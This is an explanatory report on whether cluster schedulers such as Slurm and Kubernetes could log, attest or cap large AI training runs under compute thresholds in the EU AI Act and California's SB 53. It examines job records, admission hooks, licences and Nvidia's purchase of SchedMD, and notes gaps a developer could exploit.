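# Using cluster schedulers and orchestration software to govern large AI training runs

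## What a cluster scheduler is and why regulators look at it

A cluster scheduler is a program that decides which jobs run on which machines in a computer cluster, and when. Universities and weather services have long used schedulers to share supercomputers among many users, and AI companies now use the same kind of software to allocate the chips that train large models. A scheduler needs a user's identity, the number of chips requested and the length of time they are needed, and it usually stores this information. These records interest people who want governments to keep track of the largest AI training runs. Nobody has settled whether schedulers, or the cloud companies that operate them, could log such runs, prove that the logs are true, or stop a run that exceeds a legal limit.

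### One training run, many jobs

In early 2025, a team began training the Swiss language model Apertus on Alps, the supercomputer of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The part of Alps meant for this kind of work has 10,752 Nvidia chips, four to a machine. The model's engineers describe a production run of roughly three months on up to 4,096 of these chips (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*).

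The team got its chips by submitting a chain of jobs to Slurm, a widely used scheduler, and each job had a time limit. Before a machine could join a job, a script checked that at least 90% of the memory on its chips was available. Shortly before the time limit, Slurm sent the job a signal, and the training program saved its progress and stopped. The next job then resumed from the saved copy. A Slurm setting allowed only one job in the chain to run at a time, so a crash could not leave two copies training at once. For the successor model, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a reservation that grew from about 150 machines to 600. When other users needed Alps, training moved to nights and weekends, sometimes at short notice.

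The chips in this report are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A cluster is any set of chips that works as a single system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the main reference on governing AI through its hardware, includes systems whose chips are in different places, though the chips usually share a data centre because communication between distant sites is inefficient. A training run is the whole process of adjusting a model's internal numbers on data until the model is finished. Inference is running the trained model afterwards, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question.

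Developers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers, counted in FLOP. A cruder unit is the GPU-hour, which is one chip allotted for one hour, whether or not it is busy. The technical report *Apertus* (2025) states that training the model's 70-billion-parameter version took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and around 6 million GPU-hours. It adds that the GPU-hour figure is too low because it leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems.

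A scheduler manages jobs, and one training run can consist of many jobs. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Runs have since grown, and according to *TrainMover* (2024), training jobs commonly span tens to hundreds of thousands of GPUs and last for weeks to months. A scheduler's log for a single large run is therefore likely to show many starts and stops, which someone has to recognise as parts of the same run.

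An orchestrator does more than a scheduler. It starts, places, restarts and removes programs across many machines. The main example is Kubernetes, which *AI Factories* (2025) calls the de facto standard for AI work, noting that OpenAI ran it on more than 7,000 machines to train models like GPT-3. The two kinds of software overlap, and many clusters use several programs in layers. On the clusters behind *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Kubernetes runs the machines, an add-on called Kueue holds the quotas and decides which job goes first, and a program called Ray coordinates the processes inside each training run. Some of the chips in each of those runs do only inference, producing attempts at a task, and the other chips train the model on the results. A single job can therefore include both training and inference.

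### Why computing power attracts regulators

A developer needs data, algorithms and computing power, or compute, to build an AI model. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and no authority can take them back once they are published. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on the fact that chips are hard to copy and authorities can confiscate them.

Large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a building, a power connection and permits. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off a user, and the same capacity cannot serve two users at once. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations per second each can perform. Regulation is also easier because very few companies can make advanced chips. These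 properties matter because compute drives AI progress. Developers kept finding that more compute gave better models, so the amount used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years.

As Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, this case has a gap, because finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it. For regulators to learn this, the owner would have to monitor how customers use the machines, separate AI work from everything else, and report the result, which would intrude on customers' privacy. The scheduler's records contain much of the data needed for such a report, which is the main reason for regulators to look at scheduling software.

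Governing AI through compute has limits that no scheduler can fix. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) note that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. They also note that a narrow model can be powerful with very little compute, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. They regard compute as a tool for addressing risks from a small number of very expensive models and as poorly suited to other risks.

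### The thresholds in law

Lawmakers have set compute thresholds, which impose legal duties when the compute used in training, measured in FLOP, exceeds a set amount. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives reasons for using training compute rather than other measures. A developer can estimate it before training and knows it before release. Using more compute costs more, so the duties fall on well-funded companies. A compute provider, a company that rents out or operates large numbers of AI chips, might also be able to check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets.

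The EU's AI Act sets the lower threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The developer may contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

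The 10^25 threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Erben and colleagues had advised using thresholds to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, but Bertuzzi wrote that it had not committed to doing so.

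California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Developers of these models must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) found that SB 53 was still the only significant California law on frontier developers in mid-November 2026, though the governor had asked state agencies in September for recommendations on mandatory outside verification and kill switches. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

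President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also used a threshold of 10^26, requiring developers to report on models above it, though no model had reached it at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as California filling the gap left by federal inaction.

Training Apertus took less compute than either threshold. At the speed its chips achieved, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 9 million GPU-hours, or three months on 4,096 chips. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 89 million GPU-hours, or most of a year on all 10,752 chips in that part of Alps. A run that large would have to be deliberate, and it would appear in the scheduler's records throughout that time.

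Yet the EU and California both place the duty on the model's developer, who also counts the compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, which objected that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations and called for the EU to build the capacity to check them, including those about compute use. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were and keep the ability to shut down resources used to train an advanced model, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

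### The layers of a cluster

A rule about training runs could take hold at several levels of a cluster, and different parties control them.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and firmware | Performs the arithmetic; firmware is the built-in software that starts and runs the chip | The chip maker |
| Host system | Operating system, drivers and network software on each machine | The cluster's operator, using code from chip and network makers |
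| Scheduler or orchestrator | Admits jobs, allots chips, stores job records | The operator, or a customer who rents whole machines and installs its own |
| Training code | Defines the model, splits the work across chips, saves progress | The developer |
| Billing | Charges an account for chips and time | The compute provider |

On Alps the divisions were less clear than in the table. CSCS staff patched Nvidia's driver to stop machines from crashing. They also moved machines between platforms, by changing labels in a layer underneath Slurm, to give Apertus more chips before a deadline. The researchers brought their own software packages and wrote the scripts that launched the training. The information Slurm could record about the run therefore depended on people working both above and below it.

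The layers also differ in what they reveal. The training code contains the most information, including the size of the model and the amount of data, but it belongs to the party that the law is supposed to check. Billing data covers every rented chip but contains almost no information about the work. A job record falls between them. It lists the account, the chips allotted, the start and end times, and the outcome, but does not describe the model. Often there is no second copy of the job records. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian research cluster where Slurm's database is the authority for job history and the rest of the platform deliberately does not duplicate it, so an administrator who can edit that database can edit the history.

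### Log, attest, cap

Proposals would use the scheduling layer in one of three ways. The mildest is logging, in which the operator keeps the job records of large runs and passes them, or a summary, to a regulator. Sastry and colleagues list compulsory reporting of training compute by cloud companies and developers among their options, though they stress that they disagree among themselves about which options are desirable. Logging needs little new technology, but the records are hard to interpret because a record of chips and hours is neither a FLOP count nor proof that the job was training. Inference also uses a lot of capacity. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that it made up 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business.

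Attestation backs the log with a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of which software a machine is running. An outsider could use it to check that the scheduler producing the records was the approved version. Cloud companies already offer attestation to customers who share machines with strangers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the gap between that and a system that could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the chips as substantial but narrowing.

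The third proposal is a cap, which would have the scheduler refuse or stop any run above a set total. This is harder than enforcing the quotas and time limits that schedulers already apply every day, because a run can span many jobs. On Alps, the time limit ended each Apertus job on schedule, but the training run continued for months because each new job resumed from the saved copy. A cap therefore has to add up all the jobs in a run, including any that the developer would prefer to keep separate.

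*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists classifying workloads, verifying them and enforcing limits on compute as unsolved problems.

### What would make the scheduler a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a place in a supply chain where controlling a few actors gives control over everyone who depends on them. To qualify, scheduling software would need few suppliers, no easy substitute and visibility into every large job. Advanced chips nearly meet the first two conditions, which is why governments began with them.

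Scheduling software looks like a weaker point of control, because a developer that can train a frontier model can also write or adapt a scheduler. Meta used its own scheduler, MAST, for Llama 3, according to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), and *Kant* (2025) presents another, built on Kubernetes and already running in several clusters. A single scheduler also gives only a partial view of a developer's jobs. Even the Apertus project used two separate Slurm clusters, one for training and another for preparing data and testing.

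The company that owns the machines is a better point of control than the scheduler, because a customer can replace software far more easily than several thousand chips. But *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how governments could lose control over military AI, warns that a state can also become dependent on a provider that serves as a chokepoint. According to the study, the provider's records may become the only account of what happened, with no way for the state to verify them, and a provider able to carry out a disputed order is also able to refuse it.

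## How Slurm and Kubernetes admit, place and record a job

Slurm and Kubernetes both take a request for machines, decide whether to accept it, find the machines, start the user's program and keep a record. They differ in what they record and in where an operator can add a rule. The example for both is a hypothetical job that trains a language model for 24 hours on 4,096 chips, in 512 machines with eight chips each.

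### The job in Slurm

The *Overview* by SchedMD, the Nvidia-owned company that wrote most of Slurm's code, describes Slurm's main parts. A central program, the controller, tracks the machines and the queue of waiting jobs. Each machine, or node, runs a background program that waits for work, carries it out and reports back. Another, optional program passes job records to a database. Administrators group the machines into partitions, which are queues with their own rules on job size, running time and permitted users.

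The user submits the job with a command such as sbatch, which sends the controller a script and a list of requirements. The request includes the user's numeric ID, so that nobody else can later start work inside the job. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* gives the order of what follows:

1. The controller runs any submit plugins, which are pieces of code that the operator has added.
2. It checks that the user may use the requested partition and is within the limits.
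3. If no runnable job has a higher priority, it tries to find machines immediately. Otherwise it checks only that the job could run on an empty cluster, and puts it in the queue.
4. It works out which machines would do and picks the best set, taking the network layout into account.
5. If too few machines are free, it may stop jobs of lower priority to make room, provided the operator allows this.

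The user gets a reply almost immediately, either a job number or an error.

Submit plugins are the most obvious place for a rule about large training runs. According to SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API*, the controller calls them for every job, whichever command the user typed, and they can log, change or reject the request. An operator can write one as a short script. SchedMD's own example rejects any job that does not state how many machines it needs, and a few similar lines could reject any job above a certain size that lacks a registration number.

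Such a script has to be fast, because the controller runs only one copy at a time and holds up most of its other work until the script finishes. Looking up each job in a government database over the internet could stall the whole cluster. The script also has to calculate the total number of chips, since users can request them per job, per machine, per task or per processor socket. It can only check what the user wrote, so it can require a registration number but can't verify that the job is the one the developer registered.

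Slurm attaches limits to associations, each of which is a combination of cluster, account, user and sometimes partition. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* lists dozens of these limits, including one on total GPU-minutes, which is Slurm's closest equivalent to a legal cap on training compute. By default, Slurm does not enforce the limits or require users to have an association.

Once Slurm has assigned machines to a job, it can run start scripts, called prologs, on each of them and on the controller's machine. SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide* lists the information these scripts receive, including the account, the user, the machines and the number of times the job has restarted. If a prolog fails on one of the job's machines, Slurm takes that machine out of service and returns the job to the queue. End scripts, called epilogs, run when the job finishes.

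Compute providers already use these scripts. TensorWave, which rents out chips, automatically runs its own on every job, and AWS's *Slurm prolog and epilog* describes a health check that comes with Amazon's ParallelCluster. CoreWeave, another provider, says the scripts can collect data about jobs and that those on the controller's machine can enforce policy across the system. A provider that had to report large jobs could therefore add the reporting code to scripts it already maintains. It would need to change one default, because the script on a machine normally runs only when the job first starts work there, and so never runs on a machine that the job holds but leaves idle.

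Another command, srun, starts the training program. The controller issues a digitally signed credential that names the machines, and srun sends it with a launch request to the first machine. The background program there checks the signature and forwards the request to the others, and each machine launches its share of the training code under the user's identity. This last stage bypasses the controller to reduce its load. Slurm can then detect whether the program is running and can stop it, but it does not track what the program computes.

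When the job reaches its 24-hour limit, Slurm signals the program to stop, waits for a set time and kills any processes still running. If the operator has set up accounting, the database will hold an entry for the job and separate entries for its steps, the pieces of work started inside it.

### The same job in Kubernetes

The API server is the central program in Kubernetes. Users and the system's other parts go through it to read and change a stored description of the cluster. To run a job, a user describes the state they want, and Kubernetes tries to bring it about. Here the user asks for a Job object with 512 pods, each needing eight chips. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes places, and it contains one or more packaged programs that run together on one machine.

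The API server authenticates the sender, for example from a certificate or a token, and checks whether that sender may create this kind of object. The request then goes through admission control, which corresponds to Slurm's submit plugins. Both built-in checks and outside services that the API server calls over the network can change or refuse the request. A separate party, such as an auditor, could run one of these services on its own machines. If the service does not answer, Kubernetes either refuses the request or lets it through, depending on how the operator has configured it.

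A Kubernetes admission rule that limits job size can check the Job object or the individual pods. If a Job requests 512 pods with eight chips each, a rule applied to the Job can multiply the two numbers, while one applied to the pods has to keep a running total as each eight-chip request arrives. But users can also create pods directly, which a rule applied only to Jobs would miss, so a careful operator would need to check both.

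After admission, Kubernetes stores the Job and creates its pods. The scheduler takes a pod that has no machine yet, rules out machines without enough free chips, ranks the rest and assigns the pod to one. The kubelet, an agent on that machine, detects the assignment, starts the programs and reports their status to the API server.

Kubernetes has nothing like Slurm's accounting database built in. When a user deletes a finished Job, the object disappears from the cluster's store, and the main lasting trace is the audit log, if the operator kept one. Kubernetes' *Auditing* explains that without a policy file the API server logs no events at all. The policy file sets one of four levels for each kind of request:

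| Level | What the log keeps | What it would contain about the sample job |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Metadata | The sender, the time, the action and the object | That a user created a Job at a certain time |
| Request | Also the content of the request | Also the number of pods and chips, and the name of the packaged program |
| RequestResponse | Also the API server's reply | Also the object as Kubernetes stored it |

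Kubernetes's sample audit policy keeps full content for pods but only metadata for updates to a pod's status. The entry for such an update shows that the status changed, but not whether the pod succeeded or failed. Customers of managed services may not be able to choose the policy. Google Cloud's *Audit policy* notes that Google supplies the policy file when it starts the API server.

Kubernetes can also send audit events to an outside web service as they happen, which would let an auditor hold a copy that the operator could not later edit. By default, the API server queues up to 10,000 of these events and drops any that arrive when the queue is full. A stricter mode rejects a request if the API server fails to log its arrival. Auditors might favor this mode more than operators would, because a logging failure also stops new jobs.

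The audit log records requests rather than jobs. Calculating GPU-hours from it requires finding when each of the 512 pods started and ended, then multiplying each pod's running time by the number of GPUs it held. Slurm can record the same information in one row.

### Why training needs all its chips at once

A large training job divides the model and the data among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results after each round of calculation. If a few are missing, the others wait, so 4,000 chips are no use to a job set up for 4,096. Two jobs could also each take half of a cluster and wait forever for the other half.

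The solution is to place all of a job's parts or none, which Kubernetes developers call gang scheduling. Slurm has always done this, because it allots a job's machines together. (Slurm's documentation uses "gang scheduling" for something else, in which jobs take turns on the same machines.) The standard Kubernetes scheduler places one pod at a time. According to helayoty's *Workload-Aware Scheduling in Kubernetes 1.36*, three add-ons provided gang scheduling for years: Volcano, Kueue and a coscheduling plugin. Each had its own format for describing a group of pods.

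Kubernetes has recently begun to build this in. In the first version (Kubernetes, December 2025), the scheduler sends a whole group of pods back to the queue if it has placed only some of them after five minutes. Version 1.36 added a PodGroup object and a way to process the group as a unit (Kubernetes, May 2026). The feature reached beta in version 1.37 (Kubernetes, September 2026), but Kubernetes' *Workload API* lists it as disabled by default.

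This change could also make Kubernetes logs easier to read. A PodGroup gives all the pods in a job a common label, so an auditor would not have to guess which of several thousand pods belong together. For now, a reporting tool would have to understand both the new format and the add-ons' formats.

### Slurm inside Kubernetes

Some operators run both systems together. NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* explains that most organisations that train at scale have spent years building job scripts and accounting around Slurm, and that the challenge is to bring these to Kubernetes without maintaining two separate environments. SchedMD's open-source project Slinky offers two ways to combine them. Slurm-bridge makes Slurm the scheduler for ordinary Kubernetes pods, while slurm-operator runs an entire Slurm cluster inside Kubernetes, with the controller, the database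 program and each machine's program in separate pods.

Nvidia uses slurm-operator on several of its own clusters, some with more than 8,000 GPUs, and trains language models on them daily. In Nvidia's tests, the GPUs communicated as fast as they do under Slurm alone. CoreWeave sells a similar combination of Slurm and Kubernetes called SUNK.

With slurm-operator, one worker pod occupies each machine and stays there as Slurm jobs start and finish. The sample job would run inside 512 pods that might have started weeks earlier. Because the user submitted it to Slurm, the job would not pass through Kubernetes' admission control or have its own entry in Kubernetes. An inspector who asked only for the Kubernetes audit log would learn little more than that the cluster was running. To see or stop individual jobs, the inspector would need Slurm's database and submit plugins.

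The Kubernetes audit log can still help to identify who changed Slurm's setup. In these hybrids, Kubernetes stores Slurm's configuration, and in CoreWeave's version it also stores the start and end scripts. Anyone who edits them through Kubernetes has to send a request to the API server, so if an administrator removed a reporting script, the log could record which account did it and when. Under the project's sample policy, it would not record the edit itself, because that policy keeps only metadata for most configuration changes.

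### What a job record contains

Slurm's accounting data is the closest thing in either system to a ready-made report on a training run. SchedMD's manual for *sacct*, the command that reads this data, lists more than 100 fields. The table below gives the most relevant ones, with invented values for the sample job.

| Field | Sample value | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 731204 | Tells entries apart |
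| **Account** | pretraining | Yes: who is responsible, if someone can match the account to a legal person |
| User | jdoe | Some: the person or program that submitted the job |
| JobName | run7-part12 | Little: free text chosen by the user |
| **AllocTRES** | node=512, gres/gpu=4096, gres/gpu:h100=4096 | Yes: chip type and count |
| NodeList | gpu[0001-0512] | Some: which machines, for comparison with other logs |
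| **Start** | 2026-10-05T08:00:00 | Yes |
| **End** | 2026-10-06T08:00:00 | Yes |
| **State** | TIMEOUT | Yes: the job stopped at its time limit, so another may have continued it |
| Restarts | 0 | Some: how often Slurm restarted the job |

An operator can calculate a job's GPU-hours from Slurm's records only if Slurm is configured to track GPUs. For example, a job that runs on 4,096 GPUs for 24 hours uses 98,304 GPU-hours. By default, Slurm tracks processors, memory, energy and machines, but not GPUs, as SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)* explains. In SchedMD's *sacct cannot print GPU usage information* (2021), a support engineer told an administrator looking for past GPU use in his database that the controller has to be configured to record it.

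Slurm also needs a setting to record the chip type. An administrator on the slurm-users mailing list recommends listing every type on the cluster, and shows the resulting entry for a job with one A100 chip. Without these settings, the sample record would read "node=512", and an inspector would need an inventory to find out what those machines contained.

Accounting as a whole is optional. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* describes a "nojobs" setting, which keeps the limits working but stores no information about jobs, for sites that "don't really care about utilization". Records can also disappear without any intent to hide them. If the database is down for long enough, the controller's queue of unsent records fills up and the controller starts to drop them. Many sites delete old records to keep the database manageable, and job records are not archived before deletion by default,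 according to the manual page that Ubuntu publishes.

Slurm's tool for repairing job records can erase a job's running time. Sometimes the database still lists a job as running after it has ended. When an administrator tells Slurm to fix such an entry, it sets the end time to the latest of the job's submission, eligibility and start times, according to SchedMD. It also marks the job as completed by default. A job that ran for three weeks on thousands of chips would then have a recorded running time of zero.

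Restarts can also lead a reader to undercount a job's compute. When Slurm puts a job back in the queue after a failure, the job keeps its number and gets a new record. The sacct command shows only the latest record for each number unless the reader asks for duplicates. For a run with hundreds of interruptions, like Meta's training of Llama 3, a query that omits duplicates could leave out much of the compute.

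What the record lacks is more serious, because no accounting setting fully supplies it:

- **The arithmetic.** GPU-hours include idle time. Operators who track GPUs can also store readings of their memory use and activity, but these are chip telemetry and not a count of operations.
- **The model.** There is no field for its size or design, or for the saved copy from which the job resumed.
- **The data.** The record may include the amount read from disk, which does not reveal how much text the model trained on or what was in it.
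- **The purpose.** Training, inference and a weather simulation would all fill in the same fields.

The submitted script can narrow some of these gaps because it usually names the training program and its configuration file. Slurm keeps a copy of the script if the operator turns on a setting. But the program and configuration files are stored outside the database, and the user can change them later.

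An operator could also ask users for the missing information. Slurm's WCKey field groups work across unrelated accounts, and a submit plugin could require a run number in that field for every large job. This would link the jobs in a chain like Apertus's. A developer who wanted to hide a run would enter a different number each time, so the field would mostly help to organise the records of honest developers.

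### Many jobs behind one entry

The opposite problem is harder, because a single job can contain many pieces of unrelated work. SchedMD's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a Slurm job as "just a resource allocation" and notes that some jobs launch thousands of steps. This is normal practice, and a university guide, *Single Job with Multiple Job Steps*, teaches researchers to run 50 simulations in one job.

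If the user starts each simulation with srun, Slurm normally records each one as a step, so a reader can at least count them. But a script can also start programs without srun, or start a second scheduler such as Ray, which then assigns work inside the allocation. Slurm's database would then contain one job and very few steps, however many programs ran. Oakland University's *HPC Using Job Steps* explains that a job gets one step automatically, even when its script never calls srun.

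Suppose a developer holds the 4,096 chips for 30 days, or about 2.9 million GPU-hours. It could train one model, train ten smaller ones in turn, or train for ten days and then use the chips to answer customers' questions for the other twenty. The main entry would have the same account, chips and times in every case. The submit plugin would have run once, before the work began, so it could not examine what came later.

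Short time limits reduce the problem a little. A 24-hour limit would split the month into at least 30 entries, and the submit plugin would run for each one, but the entries still wouldn't show what happened within each day. The operator also chooses the limit, and the sample configuration in SchedMD's *Overview* allows jobs on up to 4,096 machines with no time limit.

A provider knows least about the jobs on its hardware when a customer rents a whole cluster as bare machines, without a scheduler from the provider. The customer installs its own Slurm or Kubernetes, or starts programs on the machines directly. Any job records belong to the customer, whose administrators can turn off job recording, and the provider has no submit plugin or start script in the system. The provider records only the customer, the machines rented, the start and end dates, and the price.

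Renting the 512 machines in the example for a year comes to about 36 million GPU-hours, roughly four times what a run at Apertus's speed would need to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The provider might record all of it in a single line. If the same customer rented the same chips through a managed Slurm service, the provider could have an entry for every job. A law that required compute providers to hand over their job records would therefore get very different results depending on the type of contract, and a developer that wanted to reveal less could choose bare machines.

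## Who controls the scheduling software

Customers that rent bare machines install their own schedulers but rarely write them. If most install the same few programs, a regulator might reach those customers through the programs' developers. Slurm looks like the best candidate, because its main developers now work for Nvidia, which also sells the chips in most large AI clusters. Whether Slurm is a chokepoint depends on how many AI developers use it and how easily they could do without it.

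### Slurm's share of supercomputers

NVIDIA says Slurm schedules jobs on more than 65% of the systems in the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. SchedMD said Slurm runs on about 60% of supercomputers worldwide, according to Cherney and Nellis of Reuters. Both numbers come from Slurm's suppliers, and neither measures how much AI training uses Slurm.

The 65% is a share of machines, and each machine counts for 0.2% of the list regardless of its size. On the November 2026 list, the top system, LineShine in Shenzhen, was about 770 times as fast as the one in 500th place, based on the scores 翁 (2026) reported in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* for the Chinese news site Guancha.

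The list also leaves out many private AI clusters, because owners have to volunteer. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) explain that cloud companies seldom do so because running the LINPACK test takes a machine away from paid work, and because they prefer to hide the size of their largest systems from competitors. LINPACK solves equations using 64-bit numbers, while AI work mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar LINPACK scores, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. LineShine leads the list without any GPUs or other accelerators.

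AI computing has shifted to private companies, whose share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025 in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. The November 2026 TOP500 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). 翁 reported that the list's organisers attributed this to new hardware going into large AI clusters instead. Eagle is the only machine in the June top ten that TOP500 (2026) describes as cloud-based, and the top ten did not change in November.

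Alps, where Apertus was trained, is also in that top ten. Slurm's dominance on such public machines is well documented, but there is much less evidence about commercial clusters. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and they studied speed, power, cost and ownership but not scheduling software.

### Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD

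Nvidia announced on 15 December 2025 that it had acquired SchedMD. It did not disclose the price (Knobloch, *Nvidia acquires open-source provider SchedMD*). Nvidia promised to keep developing and distributing Slurm as open-source, vendor-neutral software, and to keep supporting SchedMD's hundreds of customers, who include cloud providers, AI companies and governments. Jacobsen's April 2026 talk, *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update*, listed all of SchedMD's products and services as continuing, with support from Nvidia.

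Five people, three from the AI industry and two who know supercomputer operations, told Cherney and Nellis they feared that after the deal Nvidia would subtly favour its own products, for example by updating Slurm for its own new chips before AMD's. Addison Snell, who runs the consultancy Intersect360 Research, said there was concern that Slurm could eventually work better, or even exclusively, with Nvidia's parts.

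The critics pointed to Bright Computing, a cluster software company that Nvidia bought in 2022. They said its product now runs more slowly on other companies' chips unless users do extra work. Nvidia disputes this. Other specialists told Reuters they had no immediate concern but were watching, and some hoped Nvidia's money would pay for long-awaited updates.

These worries suggest that Nvidia, as Slurm's developer, has some power over Slurm's users, who depend on it for timely updates and for support with new hardware. A regulator might try to use that power by requiring Nvidia to build logging into Slurm, but a scheduler's developer can make users accept a feature only if they can't remove it.

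### What the licences allow

Slurm is available under the GNU General Public License (The Stack, *NVIDIA schlurps Slurm, snaffles SchedMD*), and Kubernetes under the Apache License 2.0. Both licences let anyone read the code, run it for any purpose, change it and pass it on.

A company that gives somebody else a changed version of software licensed under the GPL has to provide the source code on the same terms. Under the Apache licence, it can keep its changes secret as long as it preserves the copyright notices and marks the files it changed. Neither licence requires a company to publish, or even mention, changes to a copy that it runs only for itself.

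This freedom would let developers remove a logging function that the law required in the public code. Suppose a law made Nvidia add a function to Slurm that notified a regulator of every job on more than 10,000 chips. A developer's engineers could download the source code, delete the function and install the result without breaking the licence. Nvidia could not stop them by adding a licence term, because the GPL bars anyone who distributes the software from adding restrictions. Nvidia could try to put stricter terms on future code that it owns, but the versions already published would remain free to use and change.

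A developer could also keep using an old version. According to Jacobsen, a new major release of Slurm comes out every six months and gets 18 months of support. The last release before the logging function would therefore receive official security fixes for up to a year and a half. After that, the developer's own engineers would have to adapt the fixes from newer versions.

This maintenance is the main cost of a private version. A university with two administrators might decide it isn't worth the trouble, but a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would hardly notice the expense. Logging built into the public code would therefore work best on clusters too small to reach a compute threshold.

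A law could forbid operators from removing the function, but the duty would fall on whoever runs the cluster, and the software's author would matter much less. The regulator would also need a way to detect altered versions, which is the purpose of attestation.

In October 2026 Nvidia opened up more of its scheduling software by releasing the source code of Run:ai, an orchestrator that shares out chips on Kubernetes clusters. NVIDIA (2026) names eight partners that are building it into their products, including the compute providers Crusoe and Nebius. Anyone who downloads the ready-made package must accept Nvidia's licence agreement, so Nvidia could in principle make logging a condition of using it. But the source code is under open-source licences, so a user who disliked that condition could build the program from it.

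A month later, Nvidia published a preview of tools for running Kubernetes as a managed service, under the Apache licence. According to NVIDIA (2026), data-centre operators that adopt them "retain control of their software, operations, service, and customer experience". Nvidia now writes software for both of the main ways to schedule a large training run, but each open release gives users the right to change that software without Nvidia's permission.

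### What the largest developers use

The leading developers do not all use the same scheduler. Cherney and Nellis report that Anthropic, Meta and the French company Mistral use Slurm for some tasks, including parts of AI training. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that OpenAI uses another method, based on technology from Google. That technology is probably Kubernetes, which Google engineers created and which OpenAI has used for large training runs before.

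A company that uses Slurm may not use it for every training run. Meta trained Llama 3 under another scheduler, MAST, so a logging function in Slurm would have missed that run. Google has long run its internal work on Borg, which it has described publicly but never released.

Smaller organisations write schedulers too. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, built one for its own GPU clusters, described in *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 2026). The scheduler gives projects time budgets and makes jobs take turns, so that important research spends less time in the queue.

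Chinese companies depend even less on an American developer. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, described its own scheduler, Gödel, in 2023, and Volcano, one of the add-ons that gave Kubernetes gang scheduling, began at Huawei. The Shenzhen centre is more independent still. According to 翁, its LineShine machine uses domestically controlled technology throughout, from the processor and network to the system software. A logging rule implemented through Nvidia's code would not apply to such a machine.

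### Author, operator and owner

A legal duty to log large training runs could fall on the scheduler's developer, on a company that operates it for customers, or on a chip owner that runs it itself. The table compares these three groups with the makers of advanced chips, the usual example of a chokepoint in AI.

| Control point | Concentration | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the scheduler | Slurm is on over 65% of TOP500 systems; its share of AI clusters is unknown | Change the code, keep an old version or write a new scheduler |
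| Company operating it for customers | A few cloud companies supply most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute | Rent bare machines and run its own scheduler |
| Owner running it on its own chips | Five US companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, including what they rent out | Report falsely, since no outside company keeps a second set of records |
| Makers of advanced chips | One company sells the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and one makes most of the leading AI chips | Wait years for a rival to build factories |

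**The author.** Nvidia could be required to supply a good logging tool, which would let every operator report in the same format. But Nvidia couldn't do the reporting itself, since it never receives its users' job records. Kubernetes has no single company to hold responsible, because a foundation looks after the project and programmers from many companies write the code.

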